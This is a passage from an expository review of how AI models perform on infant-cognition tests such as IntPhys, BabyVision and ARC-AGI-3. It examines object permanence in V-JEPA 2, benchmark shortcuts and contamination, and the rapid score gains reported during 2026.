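Even at the point where the impossible event happens, a model's error can be larger on the possible film. Xu and Cai describe a pair of IntPhys films for which this was true of three models. They suggest, but did not test, that this happened because the possible film contained a moving object that was missing from the impossible one. An empty patch of background is easier to predict than a moving ball, so a ball that vanishes can reduce the error.

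For the model trained on video from infants' head cameras, Xu and Cai's whole-picture and local scores mostly agreed by the end of training. But they had agreed just as often before the model had learned anything, and agreement fell to about 59% during training. Agreement also includes pairs that both methods got wrong, and the trained model's accuracy on these films was still near 50%. High agreement therefore does not show that the score measures physical understanding.

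### Looking for the hidden object inside the model

Xie and Alanwar took a more direct approach. Instead of asking whether a whole film surprised V-JEPA 2, they examined what the model predicted for the region where an object was hidden. They froze the model, so that it could not learn during the test, and proceeded as follows:

1. They drew a ball moving steadily across a textured background, with up to four other shapes moving elsewhere in the picture.
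2. They made two versions of each film. In one the ball carries on, and in the other it vanishes. The versions differ only in the strip along the ball's path, and only from that moment on.
3. They removed that strip from the model's input from the same moment, and had the model's predictor fill in the missing features.
4. They ran both complete films through the model's encoder to find out what the features should be if the ball is there and if it is not.
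5. They checked which of the two the prediction resembled more.

They repeated this over 60 scenes and reported the share in which the prediction was closer to the film with the ball. They call this share the model's belief, though the word here means nothing more than that. They also calculated how far each prediction leaned:

*e* = (distance from "absent" − distance from "present") ÷ distance between "absent" and "present"

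A positive *e* means the prediction is closer to the film with the ball. As a control, they hid the same strip in films that never contained a ball, to see how often the model would predict one anyway.

Predictions from the huge version of V-JEPA 2 favoured the ball in 92% of scenes at the first step after it was hidden, but in 0% at the next step, 0.27 seconds later. Predictions from the large and giant versions also stopped favouring the ball within 0.3 seconds. Results were better when the ball had stopped before it was hidden, but the huge version still predicted it in only 41% of scenes on average. A program that copied the last view of the ball would have predicted it in 97–98%.

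The prediction itself changed less than the fall from 92% to 0% suggests. Over that step, *e* went from +0.014 to −0.030, a small change that happened to cross the midpoint. After half a second, a trace of the ball remained, about 40% as strong as in a plain copy of the last view, but anyone relying on the model's prediction would have concluded that the ball was gone.

The information missing from the predictor's output was present in the encoder. After a box closed over a ball, a readout of the encoder's features for the box detected whether there was a ball inside with 91–100% accuracy for the next three and a half seconds. The same kind of readout, applied to the predictor's output after half a second, found the ball in only 2% of scenes.

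A control undercut the evidence that Cosmos, the model that predicts compressed video, remembered a ball hidden in a moving box. When the box opened, Cosmos gave a ball inside it a much higher probability if one had gone in than if the box had always been empty. But the probability was about as high if the ball had instead left the picture just as the box closed. Cosmos had apparently predicted a ball somewhere in the scene without tracking where it was. For a box that stayed still, the evidence of memory held up under this control.

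### Raising the score without the ability

The huge version of V-JEPA 2 that lost track of the ball within 0.3 seconds scored 84.2% on IntPhys under Xie and Alanwar's scoring. This may be partly because half of the impossible events in IntPhys happen in plain sight, so a model that got all of those right and guessed the rest would score 75%. The faint joins between clips, which nobody had yet reported, may also have raised the score.

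Xie and Alanwar then gave the predictor 3,000 steps of extra training on artificial scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The share of scenes in which it predicted the ball inside a moving box rose from 5% to 100%, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. These results seem to show that the model had learned object permanence and that its higher IntPhys score reflected the improvement.

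Other training runs showed this conclusion was wrong. The table gives their results for the huge version. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Extra training | Ball predicted in a closed box | Moving ball predicted after about 1 second out of sight | IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | at most 17% | 3% | 84.2% |
| Predicting what is in a box when it opens | 100% | – | 93.3% |
| Similar scenes without that task | at most 30% | 88% | 94.3% |
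| Scenes in which nothing moves | at most 30% | 18% | 93.8% |
| Scenes in which objects jump to random places in every frame | at most 30% | 58% | 88.7% |

Training without the box task raised the IntPhys score just as much, although the model still lost track of balls in boxes. Even training on scenes where objects jumped around at random, and so didn't persist in any useful sense, raised the score. Some of the gain must therefore come from getting used to computer-drawn films. In another run, the model trained on clips of real hands closing over coins. It learned to tell a hand that still held a coin from one whose coin had been taken away, at least on a handful of new clips, but its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance.

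These results show that the benchmark score and the ability can change independently, but Xie and Alanwar's own measure is also an imperfect test of object permanence. The training and test scenes came from the same drawing program, so a score of 100% after training was to be expected. The model still scored 85–97% with backgrounds from real video, which is more impressive. But a related test suggested that the box training had made the model predict a ball too readily. Even when the end of a film showed that the ball had gone, the model kept predicting it for more than a second. The jumping-object scenes also improved performance on hidden moving balls, so Xie and Alanwar's measure, too, partly reflects familiarity with the drawings.

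The ranking of the training runs also depended on how the researchers calculated the IntPhys score. Under a second rule, training on moving objects scored highest, and training on motionless scenes tied with training on jumping scenes. Every run in the table still scored higher than the original model. This would matter little if people used IntPhys only to compare similar models, but it matters a great deal if they treat a ten-point gain as a gain in object permanence.

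### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular test. Infants can fail a test even when they have the ability it is meant to measure. In one experiment described by Margoni and colleagues, girls of four and a half months were surprised when an object rolled through an obstacle behind a screen, but boys were not. Depth vision develops later in boys, so the boys could not tell whether the obstacle was in the object's way. When the layout was clearer, both girls and boys passed at two and a half months.

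*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the distinction between ability and test performance also applies to AI. Extra demands in a task can hide what a model is able to do, and asking a language model a question is not the same as measuring the probabilities it assigns to the answers. The wording of a question and limits on the number of video frames can also make a multimodal language model fail a test of hidden objects.

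The results for V-JEPA 2 show how much the test method can matter. The model was trained to predict missing features with about 90% of the picture hidden, but Xie and Alanwar's main test left most of the picture visible. When they hid 90% of the surroundings and let the model watch the ball for longer beforehand, the huge version kept track of it for 1.1 seconds instead of losing it within 0.3. The large and giant versions did not improve. A possible reason for the improvement, which Xie and Alanwar treat as a hypothesis, is that the predictor normally fills a gap from the patches next to it and uses earlier frames only when those patches are missing.

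Saying that a model has the competence but failed to show it can excuse any failure, so the explanation is useful only if it predicts what would make the failure go away. For instance, if the problem is too few frames, more frames should help. Xie and Alanwar doubled and quadrupled the frame rate, and the huge version still lost the moving ball after about 0.3 seconds. Too few frames therefore do not explain that result, although they may well explain a language model's failure on a ten-second film.

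Whether performance or competence matters more depends on why someone is asking. Someone deciding whether to trust a robot in a kitchen needs to know how it performs with the cameras and software it will actually use. If it acts as though the cup behind the kettle does not exist, information about the cup in its encoder will not help. But someone asking what a model could do with better instructions or a little more training needs to know about its competence, and a single failed test is much weaker evidence about that.

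### Child tests that models may have read

Language models raise another problem because the best-known child tests are all over the internet. Ying and colleagues discuss the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out when children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. Young children tend to point to the box, where the marble really is.

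Researchers have given versions of the Sally-Anne test to many language models, and some have concluded that the models understand other minds. Ying and colleagues reject this conclusion for two reasons. First, the models have probably seen the story and its answer in their training data, whereas a child has not. Second, the test covers only one part of understanding other minds. A review they cite counted 220 tasks and measures that psychologists have used for the whole. The test was meant to detect a milestone in children, who normally acquire the other parts as well, but nobody has shown that a language model with one part also has the others.

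A language model will usually do better on a test it has seen before, but Margoni and colleagues warn that infants may do worse, because they are busy remembering where they saw it. The remedy for this contamination is to write new items that require the same ability but look different from the published ones.

More broadly, Ying and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers establish construct validity. Before building a benchmark, designers should define the ability, its parts, and the behaviour each part should produce when the test changes. They should then check that those parts also belong together in the models. V-JEPA 2 shows why this check is needed. After extra training with one way of hiding parts of the video, the large version kept track of a moving ball for more than a second but usually lost a stationary one. With a different mixture, it always kept the stationary ball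 but predicted that a moving one had stopped where it was last seen. "Object permanence" may name a single ability in infants, but in these models it covers at least two, and training can produce one without the other.

Ying and colleagues also checked the official answers to nine benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning by asking 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer only about 70% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Physics benchmarks are less prone to this problem, because an object in a film either vanished or did not, but it is a serious problem for infant tests of helping, fairness or other people's intentions.

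### How to read a score

Anyone who meets a claim that an AI system has passed or failed an infant test can ask:

1. **How well would a system with no grasp of objects do?** The chance level is only a minimum. Results from an untrained network or a simple detector of image changes are more informative.
2. **Does the effect disappear when the violation does?** A good control keeps the unusual movement or picture and makes the event possible.
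3. **Is the surprise in the right place?** A large error in an empty corner of the picture is not evidence about the ball.
4. **Could the system take in what it needed?** Check the number of frames, how long the object stays hidden and, for language models, the wording of the question.
5. **Has the system met the test before?** This includes training on films made with the same software as well as reading the answers.
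6. **Does a different test of the same ability agree?** If training raises one score and leaves the other unchanged, at least one of them measures something else.
7. **Who is the human comparison?** A difference in looking time averaged over a group of infants is not a percentage, and adults who follow instructions are not infants.

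## Whether advanced abilities in AI depend on infant ones

If a model fails an infant test that holds up on all of these points, it lacks an ability that infants have. This casts doubt on its other abilities only if they depend on the missing one. In children, later abilities do seem to depend on earlier ones. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) described early reasoning about objects, agents, places and number as "crucial foundations for later learning".

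Li and colleagues give an example of a later ability that largely depends on an earlier one. Children learn to imagine another person's point of view between about three and six, and fully understand other people's intentions at around 12. If AI works the same way, a system that is weak at the early abilities should either be weak at the later ones too or, as the hazard view predicts, do well on tests of them only until someone changes the details.

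Advanced abilities in AI may not depend on infant ones. Luo and colleagues point out that core knowledge appears too early in childhood to come from language, so children probably build language on it. Language models, by contrast, learn all their reasoning from language.

### Twelve abilities in 230 models

Li and colleagues sorted the 12 abilities in their benchmark by Piaget's stages of development. The sensorimotor stage runs from birth to about two years, the concrete operational stage begins at about seven, and the formal operational stage begins at 11 or 12. Li and colleagues treat the years from two to seven as a transition and wrote no separate tests for them. The table shows the percentage of questions that people and three of the models answered correctly.

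| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary (where one object ends and another begins) | Sensorimotor | 86 | 87 | 79 | 81 |
| Continuity | Sensorimotor | 79 | 63 | 64 | 61 |
| Object permanence | Sensorimotor | 88 | 53 | 57 | 74 |
| Spatiality (where things are) | Sensorimotor | 76 | 68 | 61 | 65 |
| Perceptual constancy (a distant ball has not shrunk) | Sensorimotor | 91 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
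| Intuitive physics | Concrete | 92 | 59 | 75 | 57 |
| Perspective-taking (what someone else sees) | Concrete | 92 | 43 | 55 | 74 |
| Conservation (pouring water does not change how much there is) | Concrete | 89 | 70 | 78 | 77 |
| Hierarchy (all roses are flowers) | Concrete | 72 | 58 | 75 | 50 |
| Intentions (what someone else wants) | Formal | 82 | 85 | 88 | 35 |
| Mechanical reasoning | Formal | 88 | 78 | 85 | 58 |
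| Tool use | Formal | 92 | 97 | 98 | 92 |

The main results cover 230 multimodal models, 25 of them commercial and 205 open, although an appendix gives the number left after filtering as 219. On average, the models did significantly better on the formal operational abilities than on the earlier ones. Larger models did better on the late abilities, but size helped significantly less with seven of the nine earlier ones. Larger models were worse at perspective-taking. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not differ significantly from comparable models on 10 of the 12 abilities.

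The newest models in the study, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. Nobody seems to have published scores on this benchmark for later models, which may do much better. ARC Prize, for example, lists models from November 2026 at 98–100% on the third version of Chollet's ARC test.

The benchmark's stages also separate early and late abilities too sharply. Infants of about six months already recognize simple goals and expect solid objects to block each other, yet the benchmark places intentions in the last stage and intuitive physics in the stage that begins at age seven. A model that does well on "late" questions may therefore be using an ability that appears early in children.

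The questions also differ in format. A tool-use question needs only a picture, while a conservation question needs a video or several frames. Li and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they analysed single images, multiple images and videos separately. However, fewer than ten of the single-image questions tested object permanence, so this check is weak evidence on whether models did badly on permanence because they struggle with video.

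### Which abilities go together

If understanding intentions depends on perspective-taking, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the other. Li and colleagues tested for this pattern by correlating models' scores on different abilities. Several of the late abilities correlated strongly with each other, but permanence, spatiality and continuity correlated only weakly with most later abilities. Perspective-taking, conservation and intuitive physics also correlated weakly with abilities from other stages. Li and colleagues concluded that the models' later abilities do not depend on their earlier ones.

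Li and colleagues also found that, for ten of the 12 abilities, models with higher scores did better on most of 26 public benchmarks. They took this as support for the view that core knowledge is essential to advanced reasoning. But a model with more and better training tends to do better on almost everything, which would produce these correlations even if no ability depended on any other.

Weak correlations are ambiguous as well, because a noisy test correlates weakly with everything. A standard formula in psychology gives the size of the effect:

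observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models rather than chance. If the true correlation between object permanence and mechanical reasoning is 0.8, but the permanence test has a reliability of only 0.3 and the mechanical test 0.9, the observed correlation would be about 0.42. The permanence test is quite likely to have low reliability if most models are close to guessing on it.

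Individual models are more informative. GPT-4o scored 85% on intentions but only 43% on perspective-taking, while InternVL3-78B scored 35% on intentions and 74% on perspective-taking. Like InternVL3-78B, seven of the 30 models with published scores did better at perspective-taking. Their results are compatible with the dependence claim, since children also have the earlier ability, perspective-taking, for years before the later one. GPT-4o's results count against the claim, unless its score on intentions is misleading.

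### Changing the right answer

Li and colleagues used a method they call concept hacking to look for misleading scores. They altered pictures so that the same question had the opposite answer, and left the irrelevant details alone. In one original picture, a bridge running out to sea looks narrower in the distance, but its width is constant. In the altered picture, the bridge really does taper.

A model that understands perceptual constancy should get both pictures right. If it has only learned that narrowing bridges are an illusion, it will get the original right and the altered one wrong. If it treats objects as shrinking with distance, it will get the original wrong and the altered one right by luck. GPT-4o explained the tapering bridge in the altered picture as an optical illusion, just as it would have explained the original.

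Most models scored above chance on both kinds of picture but below people, and almost none did equally well on both. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. The experiment used only 45 pairs, fewer than four per ability on average, so it is better evidence that models use shortcuts than of how much each ability depends on them.

In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to conservation on a much larger scale. They made 192 videos in which something changes appearance but not quantity, as when someone spreads out a row of coins, and 192 matching videos in which the quantity does change. Each question has three possible answers. For the coins, these are that the upper row has more, the lower row has more, or both rows have the same number.

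A model that always answered "the same" would get every conservation video right and every matching video wrong, scoring 50% overall without understanding anything. That is well above the chance level of 33%. Many of the 112 models tended to answer this way, and models that did better on the conservation videos tended to do worse on the matching ones (a correlation of −0.51). Random guessing would get both videos of a pair right about 11% of the time (⅓ × ⅓), but 82 of the models did so less than 10% of the time. Overall accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%, compared with 98% for six people who answered a sample of the questions.

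### Infants and networks watch the same films

Infants also have expectations about agents, and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests these with cartoons of simple shapes moving around a grid. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the same cartoons to infants and neural networks. The 58 infants, about 11 months old, took part in 288 sessions by video call. In each of six tasks, an infant watched eight cartoons that set up an expectation and then saw two endings.

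The researchers compared three networks, two that predicted the shape's next move and one that predicted the next frame. All three first trained on thousands of similar cartoons with no surprising endings. The researchers measured each network's surprise as its largest prediction error during an ending.

| Task | Ending meant to be more surprising | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Two objects swap places, and the shape goes to the one it used to ignore | Looked longer (p = 0.049) | More surprised by the other ending |
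| Multi-agent | The familiar shape changes its goal, rather than a newcomer choosing that object | No; looked slightly longer at the newcomer (p = 0.07) | About chance on the full benchmark |
| Inaccessible goal | The shape changes its goal although it could still reach the old one | No difference (p = 0.89) | The video network seemed to succeed, perhaps by a simple rule |
| Efficient agent | A shape that always took the shortest route makes a needless detour | Looked longer (p = 0.008) | More surprised, like the infants |
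| Inefficient agent | Neither; a shape that always made detours makes another or goes straight | No clear difference (p = 0.12) | More surprised when it went straight |
| Instrumental action | The shape fetches a key although nothing blocks its way | No difference (p = 0.85) | More surprised only if there was no barrier at all |

Infants showed significant surprise in only two of the six tasks. The networks' predictions matched the infants' expectations about the needless detour but not about the swapped objects. After the swap, infants expected the shape to pursue the same object, whereas the networks predicted it would go to the same place. The networks also predicted that a shape that had made detours would keep making them. They seem to have learned patterns of movement, while the infants expected the shape to have a goal.

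These were small networks trained on cartoons, so the result is weak evidence about large language models. The benchmark's answer key also differs from what infants do. The 11-month-olds did not show the expected surprise on the multi-agent task, but a later model scored 99% on it. That model, which had built-in assumptions about goals and received the positions of the shapes as data, scored 95–100% on every task.

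*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) added eight tasks with more than one agent. The researchers based the new tasks on earlier experiments and did not test infants on them. Some of those experiments concern infants' preference for helpers, which the study across 37 laboratories later did not find. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next frame of the cartoons. Guessing would score 50% on the tasks.

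| Task | What the model should expect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Approach: social | A shape copies the movements of a companion | 38.6% |
| Approach: instrumental | It copies less when the movement could have another purpose | 50.2% |
| Goal: agent | A self-moving shape pursues the same object | 40.8% |
| Goal: object | A shape that something else pushes has no favourite object | 53.5% |
| True belief | A shape that saw the object move looks in the new place | 97.5% |
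| False belief | A shape that did not see the move looks in the old place | 2.4% |
| Helping | A shape approaches one that helped it | 60.7% |
| Hindering | A shape avoids one that got in its way | 58.3% |

The false-belief score shows that the model nearly always expected the shape to go where the object really was, whatever the shape had seen. Its 97.5% score on true belief is therefore not evidence that it tracked what the shape believed.

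### The order in which models learn

Another way to look for dependence is to follow a model through training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) did this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, using variants of the Sally-Anne story. In some variants, the character looking for the object has seen it move. Some questions were about facts, such as where the object was at the end, and others were about where that character would look for it.

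Models generally learned to answer the factual questions first, and did better on them. After the main stage of training, only the two largest models in one family beat chance on questions about false beliefs, and only when the last sentence of the story mentioned what the character thought. The dependence claim predicts this order. But the factual questions are also easier, and easy things tend to be learned first whether or not harder things depend on them. The models' grasp of the facts was also odd. When Rivière and colleagues asked where the character who had moved the object would look, what the other character had seen affected the best model's answer, though it should have made no difference.

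A video model called BabyZWM learned in a less childlike order. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) measured how much of its training the model needed to make 80% of its eventual improvement on each ability. Intuitive physics took 9% of training, but picking out separate objects took 70%. If a grasp of physics had to be built on a grasp of objects, as the PLATO results suggested, one would expect the reverse. The comparison is rough, because each ability has its own test and ceiling, and nobody has yet run matching tests on children.

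### Are the advanced abilities hollow?

One reading of these results is that models lack the advanced abilities they seem to have, and answer familiar questions correctly using patterns that fail elsewhere. The bridges and coins show that this happens. So does a finding cited in *BabyVision* (2026) that models could score 42.9% on a set of college-level questions about pictures without seeing the pictures.

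The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to explain by shortcuts. Shortcuts work on multiple-choice tests because the examiner sees only the final answer, which bad reasoning can still get right. The Lean checker rejects a proof if any step is invalid, and Claude had no earlier proof to copy. Claude may well have used rough hunches to decide what to try, as mathematicians do, but the checker would have rejected any that did not work. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem, but the statement is short enough to read.

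The proof therefore shows that AI has at least one very advanced ability, but not that this ability is independent of infant ones. Showing independence would require the same model to also fail a valid infant test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 32% on object permanence in early 2025, but the Claude that worked on the proof is a much later model and may do far better. Alpöge also guided the work, so he could have supplied any insight that needed a human grasp of the world.

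Number theory is also unlikely to depend on understanding hidden objects. It is more plausible that reasoning about machines depends on intuitive physics, or that reasoning about people depends on perspective-taking. The proof is not evidence for or against these narrower claims.

### Real abilities built another way

A model could also have a real ability without the foundation that supports it in children. For example, a child might work out which way the last gear in a row of connected gears turns by imagining the movement. A model could instead use the rule that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so the last turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd. This rule works for a row of any length, but relying on it would be a shortcut in the bad sense if the model still applied it to a picture in which two of the gears did not touch.

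Li and colleagues accept that intelligence might be possible without human-like core knowledge, but they argue that core knowledge may consist of principles that any intelligent system needs, since some animals have it too. In that case, AI should acquire these abilities as it becomes more capable, whatever methods its developers use. Model size had a weak effect in their own study, which counts against this prediction. The later improvement of language models on IntPhys 2 fits it, unless the models trained on the published test.

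### Failures of sight

Models may understand that hidden objects still exist but fail to see what is happening in the pictures. GPT-4o's 53% on object permanence could easily reflect a failure to follow a ball under moving cups. *BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) describes most of the classic reasoning tasks for children as trivial for the best language models when presented in words. However, the wording often supplies part of the answer. For example, a story that mentions a ball under a cup already includes the fact that the ball is still there.

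One of Li and colleagues' results suggests another kind of hidden competence. When they explained the concept behind a question before asking it, the models' accuracy rose by more than 6%. The explanation did not change the picture the models were shown, so they must have had some relevant knowledge that they were not using.

Poor vision explains the conservation results less easily. The models did no better when they were given 16 frames instead of three, or when people chose the most informative frames. In control experiments, the models already tended to answer "the same" based on the text. Poor vision also does not explain all the failures on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. One network trained with the shapes' coordinates scored 82% on the goal-directed task, compared with 74% for the transformer that received only pictures, but both scored about 50% on the multi-agent task.

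Different abilities probably have different explanations. Models may fail to track a ball under cups mostly because of problems with visual perception, while they often answer conservation questions correctly without understanding conservation. Their ability to prove theorems is real, but nobody knows whether it is related to the other two abilities.

### An experiment to tell them apart

In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) gave a network an infant concept, animacy, directly. Their networks had to predict where a character would go after two objects swapped places. An animate character, such as a person, would follow the object, while an inanimate one, such as a suitcase, would go to the same place as before. One network received a label for whether the character was animate, with no explanation of what the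 label meant. The other had to learn the difference without the label.

The network with the label reached 100% accuracy after training on 320 examples. The one without it reached about 80%, or 87% with four times as many examples. On characters new to both, the network with the label scored 100% and the other scored 65%. The early concept clearly helped, which is not very surprising because the right answer depended entirely on whether the character was animate. But a network can also learn much of the task without the label.

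A similar experiment on a larger model could separate the three readings. Researchers would start with a model that fails hidden-object tests but does well on mechanical puzzles, and make three copies:

1. The first trains on films in which objects go out of sight and come back, until it passes new tests made with different software.
2. The second trains on the same number of films in which everything stays in view. This control matters because Xie and Alanwar found that almost any practice with computer-drawn films raised V-JEPA 2's score.
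3. The third trains on films in which hidden objects vanish at random, until it loses any expectation that they persist.

The researchers would then test the original and all three copies on mechanical puzzles. Each puzzle would come in familiar and altered versions, and each version would be given both as a picture and as an exact description in words.

| If mechanical reasoning is... | The original model should... | After the extra training... |
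|---|---|---|
| Hollow for lack of the infant ability | Fail the altered puzzles in both pictures and words | Only the first copy improves on the altered puzzles |
| Real but built another way | Solve the altered puzzles | The first copy gains nothing, and the third loses nothing |
| Real but held back by poor vision | Solve the altered puzzles in words but not in pictures | The first two copies improve, but only on pictures |

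The third copy matters most for the dependence claim, because teaching a model about hidden objects can show that the knowledge helps with mechanical puzzles, but only removing that knowledge can show that the model needs it. Researchers would also have to check that the third copy could still do unrelated tasks, such as correcting grammar, in case the strange films had damaged more than its knowledge of hidden objects.

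If the first copy did not improve, the reason might be that it learned about hidden objects too late. Children understand hidden objects before they learn about machines, whereas this model would learn about them after its way of solving mechanical puzzles was already fixed. A fairer test would be to train new models from scratch and teach some of them the infant abilities first, as Li and colleagues suggest developers should do. That is affordable for small models, but only a few companies could do it with a model as capable as the one that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

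## How fast the gaps have closed and how much data it took

That experiment needs a capable model that still fails tests of basic abilities, and such models are getting harder to find. During 2026 the best scores on two well-known benchmarks of these abilities rose from poor to nearly perfect, at least when models had some help. The failures may never have reflected lasting limits, or developers may have found ways to get models through the tests without giving them the abilities. Children still have one clear advantage in that they learn language from far fewer words than models do.

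### BabyVision in January 2026

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) set out to test visual skills that depend as little as possible on language. They took ideas from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, picked about 100 example pictures, and searched the web for similar ones. They kept 388 questions of 22 types from about 4,000 candidates, and two experts independently checked each answer.

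| Group | Types | Example | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | 8 | Find the one figure that differs from the rest | 92.3% | 46.2% | 27.3% |
| Visual tracking | 5 | Follow one line through a tangle | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% |
| Spatial perception | 5 | Count the blocks in a stack | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% |
| Pattern recognition | 4 | Choose the picture that continues a rotation | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% |
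| All | 22 | | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the models, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 14.2%. The adult figures come from 16 people with university degrees who answered every question. The researchers also tested 80 children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, but gave them only 20 questions so that the test would fit into one 45-minute lesson. Most models scored lower on these questions than the average three-year-old. Gemini scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds.

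The comparison with adults is much firmer than the one with children, because twenty points on a 20-question test is four questions and all the children came from one school. Despite the benchmark's name, no babies were tested, and some of the questions, such as working out how a cube unfolds, would be far too hard for them.

One picture shows three tangled lines that lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described the route of each line in words, switched lines at a crossing, and put the cup and the apple core in each other's bins. Chen and colleagues blamed a "verbalization bottleneck", in which models translate a picture into something like language before reasoning about it and lose whatever words capture badly, such as the exact curve of a line. They thought progress might require new model designs.

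They also tried two remedies, without much success. Training a small Qwen model on 1,400 similar questions raised its overall score from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its visual tracking score fell slightly. They then let image generators draw their answers onto the pictures, which should have avoided the need for words. The best generator answered 18.3% of an adapted set of questions correctly and solved none of the mazes.

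### BabyVision by August

Scores on developers' own pages rose quickly over the next seven months. The figures below come from Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the table Kimi (2026) published with its K3 model, and the model card for Qwen3.8-27B by Qwen, Alibaba's AI team. "With code" means the model could write and run programs while working on a question.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Without code | With code |
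|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | February | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | April | 28.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | – | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | – | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | July | – | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August | 65.7% | 85.6% |

Letting a model run code makes a big difference to its score. A program can enlarge one corner of a picture, or follow a line pixel by pixel through a crossing where a description in words goes wrong. The adults had no such help, so Claude Fable 5's 90.5% with code is not directly comparable with their 94.1%. Scores with code are a better guide to what a system can get done, since real systems can usually run it, while scores without code are better evidence of what the model perceives.

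The cleanest comparison is between Qwen's two smaller models. Both have 27 billion parameters, neither used code for this score, and Qwen released them less than four months apart, on 22 April and 14 August. The score rose from 28.9% to 65.7%. Qwen says the later model builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5, which came out in February, so most of the gain probably came from training. This counts against the idea that fixing these particular failures required a new design, and it weakens LeCun's claim that language models cannot acquire the basics.

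The training may have included many similar puzzles. BabyVision's questions have been public since January, and some of its creators work at Alibaba or at Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi. But models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than Kimi's in Kimi's own table, so a company didn't need a connection to the benchmark's creators to score well. The earlier attempt with 1,400 practice questions also gained less than five points, although it used a small model and only three days of training.

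Catching up on BabyVision had little to do with programming skill. According to Qwen's model card, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.6% on BabyVision without code, about a fifth of Qwen3.8-27B's score, but the two models were fairly close on coding tests. Opus scored 78.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to Qwen's 73.0%, and 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro to Qwen's 61.7%.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's ARC test, came out in March 2026 and replaces still puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how things affect one another, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games assume only core knowledge and people can solve all of them. No infant could play them, so ARC-AGI-3 tests what a player can build on infant concepts, rather than whether the player has those concepts in the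 form infants do.

The score depends on how far the player gets and how few actions it takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. A typical person would therefore score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

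| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that Opus 4.6 had the best score at the launch. The Opus 5 score is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The standard scores for November come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The higher November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* does not name the setup, but its GPT-6 score matches the score from the adapted setup.

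The two setups differ in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. OpenAI found that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but without the reasoning it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest parts too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

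Chollet accepted the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now reports both setups.

Models seemed unable to learn new games partly because the standard test did not keep their memory. With its memory kept, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, far above its best standard score. But memory does not explain everything, since GPT-5.6 Sol also had its memory kept and reached only 38% on the public games. About five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra came close to 100% on the semi-private games.

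The models also play differently from people. They receive each frame as text, so a high score doesn't measure their visual perception. GPT-6 Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand, noting details such as the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. An infant keeps track of a hidden toy without writing anything down. The model seems to have a real tracking ability that works differently from an infant's, at least in games where a grid of symbols captures everything that matters.

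### General ability or training for the test

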